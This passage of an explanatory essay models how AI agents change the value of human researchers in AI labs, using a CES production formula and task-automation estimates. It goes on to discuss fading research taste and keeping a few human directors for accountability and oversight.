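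Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *X* the amount of work the agents can do, measured in researchers. If the laboratory divides people and agents among the tasks as well as possible, its research output is:

*R* = (α^(1/σ) × *X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Adding agents makes *X* larger, but the human-only tasks keep output below a ceiling of *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). If the human-only share of tasks halves, this ceiling rises about sixfold, because people can spend more time on each remaining task and fewer tasks delay the rest.

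The ceiling is also proportional to *L*, so a laboratory with abundant agents that halved the human-only share could produce the same output with about a sixth of its researchers, or six times as much with all of them. The model holds the number of researchers fixed, so it doesn't predict which option a laboratory would choose.

The table applies the formula to an invented case with 100 researchers and agents that can do the work of 10,000.

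| Share of tasks AI can do | Output, in researchers | Gain from hiring 10 more people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 9% |
| 90% | 6,800 | 3% |
| More than about 99% | 10,100 | 0.1% |

When AI can do half the tasks, human labour is by far the scarcest input, and each extra person is valuable. When AI can do more than about 99% of them, the formula no longer applies and output is *L* + *X*. A person then adds no more than an agent doing one researcher's work, and the laboratory would lose almost nothing by employing fewer people. So the same model can support either view, depending on how much of the research AI can do.

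Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks from METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks by an estimated 3.45 doublings, or about elevenfold. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22 doublings, so the true effect could be much smaller. The estimate also relies on tasks that a skilled human can finish in a known time. Choosing a research question isn't one of these, so AI may take over a director's work more slowly than estimated.

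All human researchers are also interchangeable in the model. Yet Tadepalli himself argues that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A laboratory that needs better judgement can't get it just by hiring more people.

### Judgement needs practice

Human judgement could also decline for lack of practice. If research taste comes from experience with experiments, as *Research is exploration* argues, it can go out of date, since lessons from one generation of models may not apply to the next. If a third of a researcher's taste became obsolete each year, she would have about 30% of it left after three years without seeing any experiments.

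In this way, a shortage of chips could lead to a shortage of capable directors. If the invented laboratory doubled its compute to 20,000 chips, it could support 200 directors. But it might find only the 100 who had been directing research all along, because the others had lost the skill or never had a chance to learn it.

A laboratory can reduce this risk using almost no compute. Watching other people's experiments probably builds taste too, so researchers without chips could read colleagues' plans and predict the results before they come in. Their predictions would also help managers see who has good judgement.

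Researchers are likely to learn less from summaries written by agents, because these may leave out instructive failed attempts and odd results. AI-assisted review might therefore let a director handle more experiments now but weaken her judgement over time. No one seems to have measured how quickly research taste fades, either in people who work through agents or in people with no compute.

### Keeping people for accountability

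A laboratory may keep human directors even if AI systems choose better experiments, because it wants a person to answer for important decisions. Pachocki writes that OpenAI should avoid fully automated AI development without human oversight, for the sake of human control. That reason would still apply if AI judgement improved.

The number of people kept for accountability depends on how many decisions need a human and how long each one takes. Suppose the invented laboratory runs 100 research directions, and each requires four decisions a month that a person must understand and approve. At two hours per decision, that is 800 hours of work a month. If each person can spend 100 hours a month on these decisions, the laboratory needs eight people. It would still need eight if it doubled its chips and used them to make the same experiments larger.

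A person in this position needs enough time to understand the plans and the authority to refuse them, or she is a director in name only. She may also need a few chips to repeat an experiment she doubts.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* argues against limiting people to reviewing finished work, because a company that sees human review as a bottleneck has a reason to automate it. The paper proposes that people instead guide research while it is under way, when their choices can still change which paths the agents explore.

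Accountability need not involve many people. In The Decoder's March 2026 report *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki says people should stay in charge and set the goals. But he also expects a handful of people to do work that once took huge organisations, and warns that this would create "extremely concentrated power". A laboratory that shared his concern could involve more people than efficiency required, for example by having two people from different teams approve each decision. In the invented laboratory, this would raise the number of directors from eight to 16 without any change in chips or research taste.
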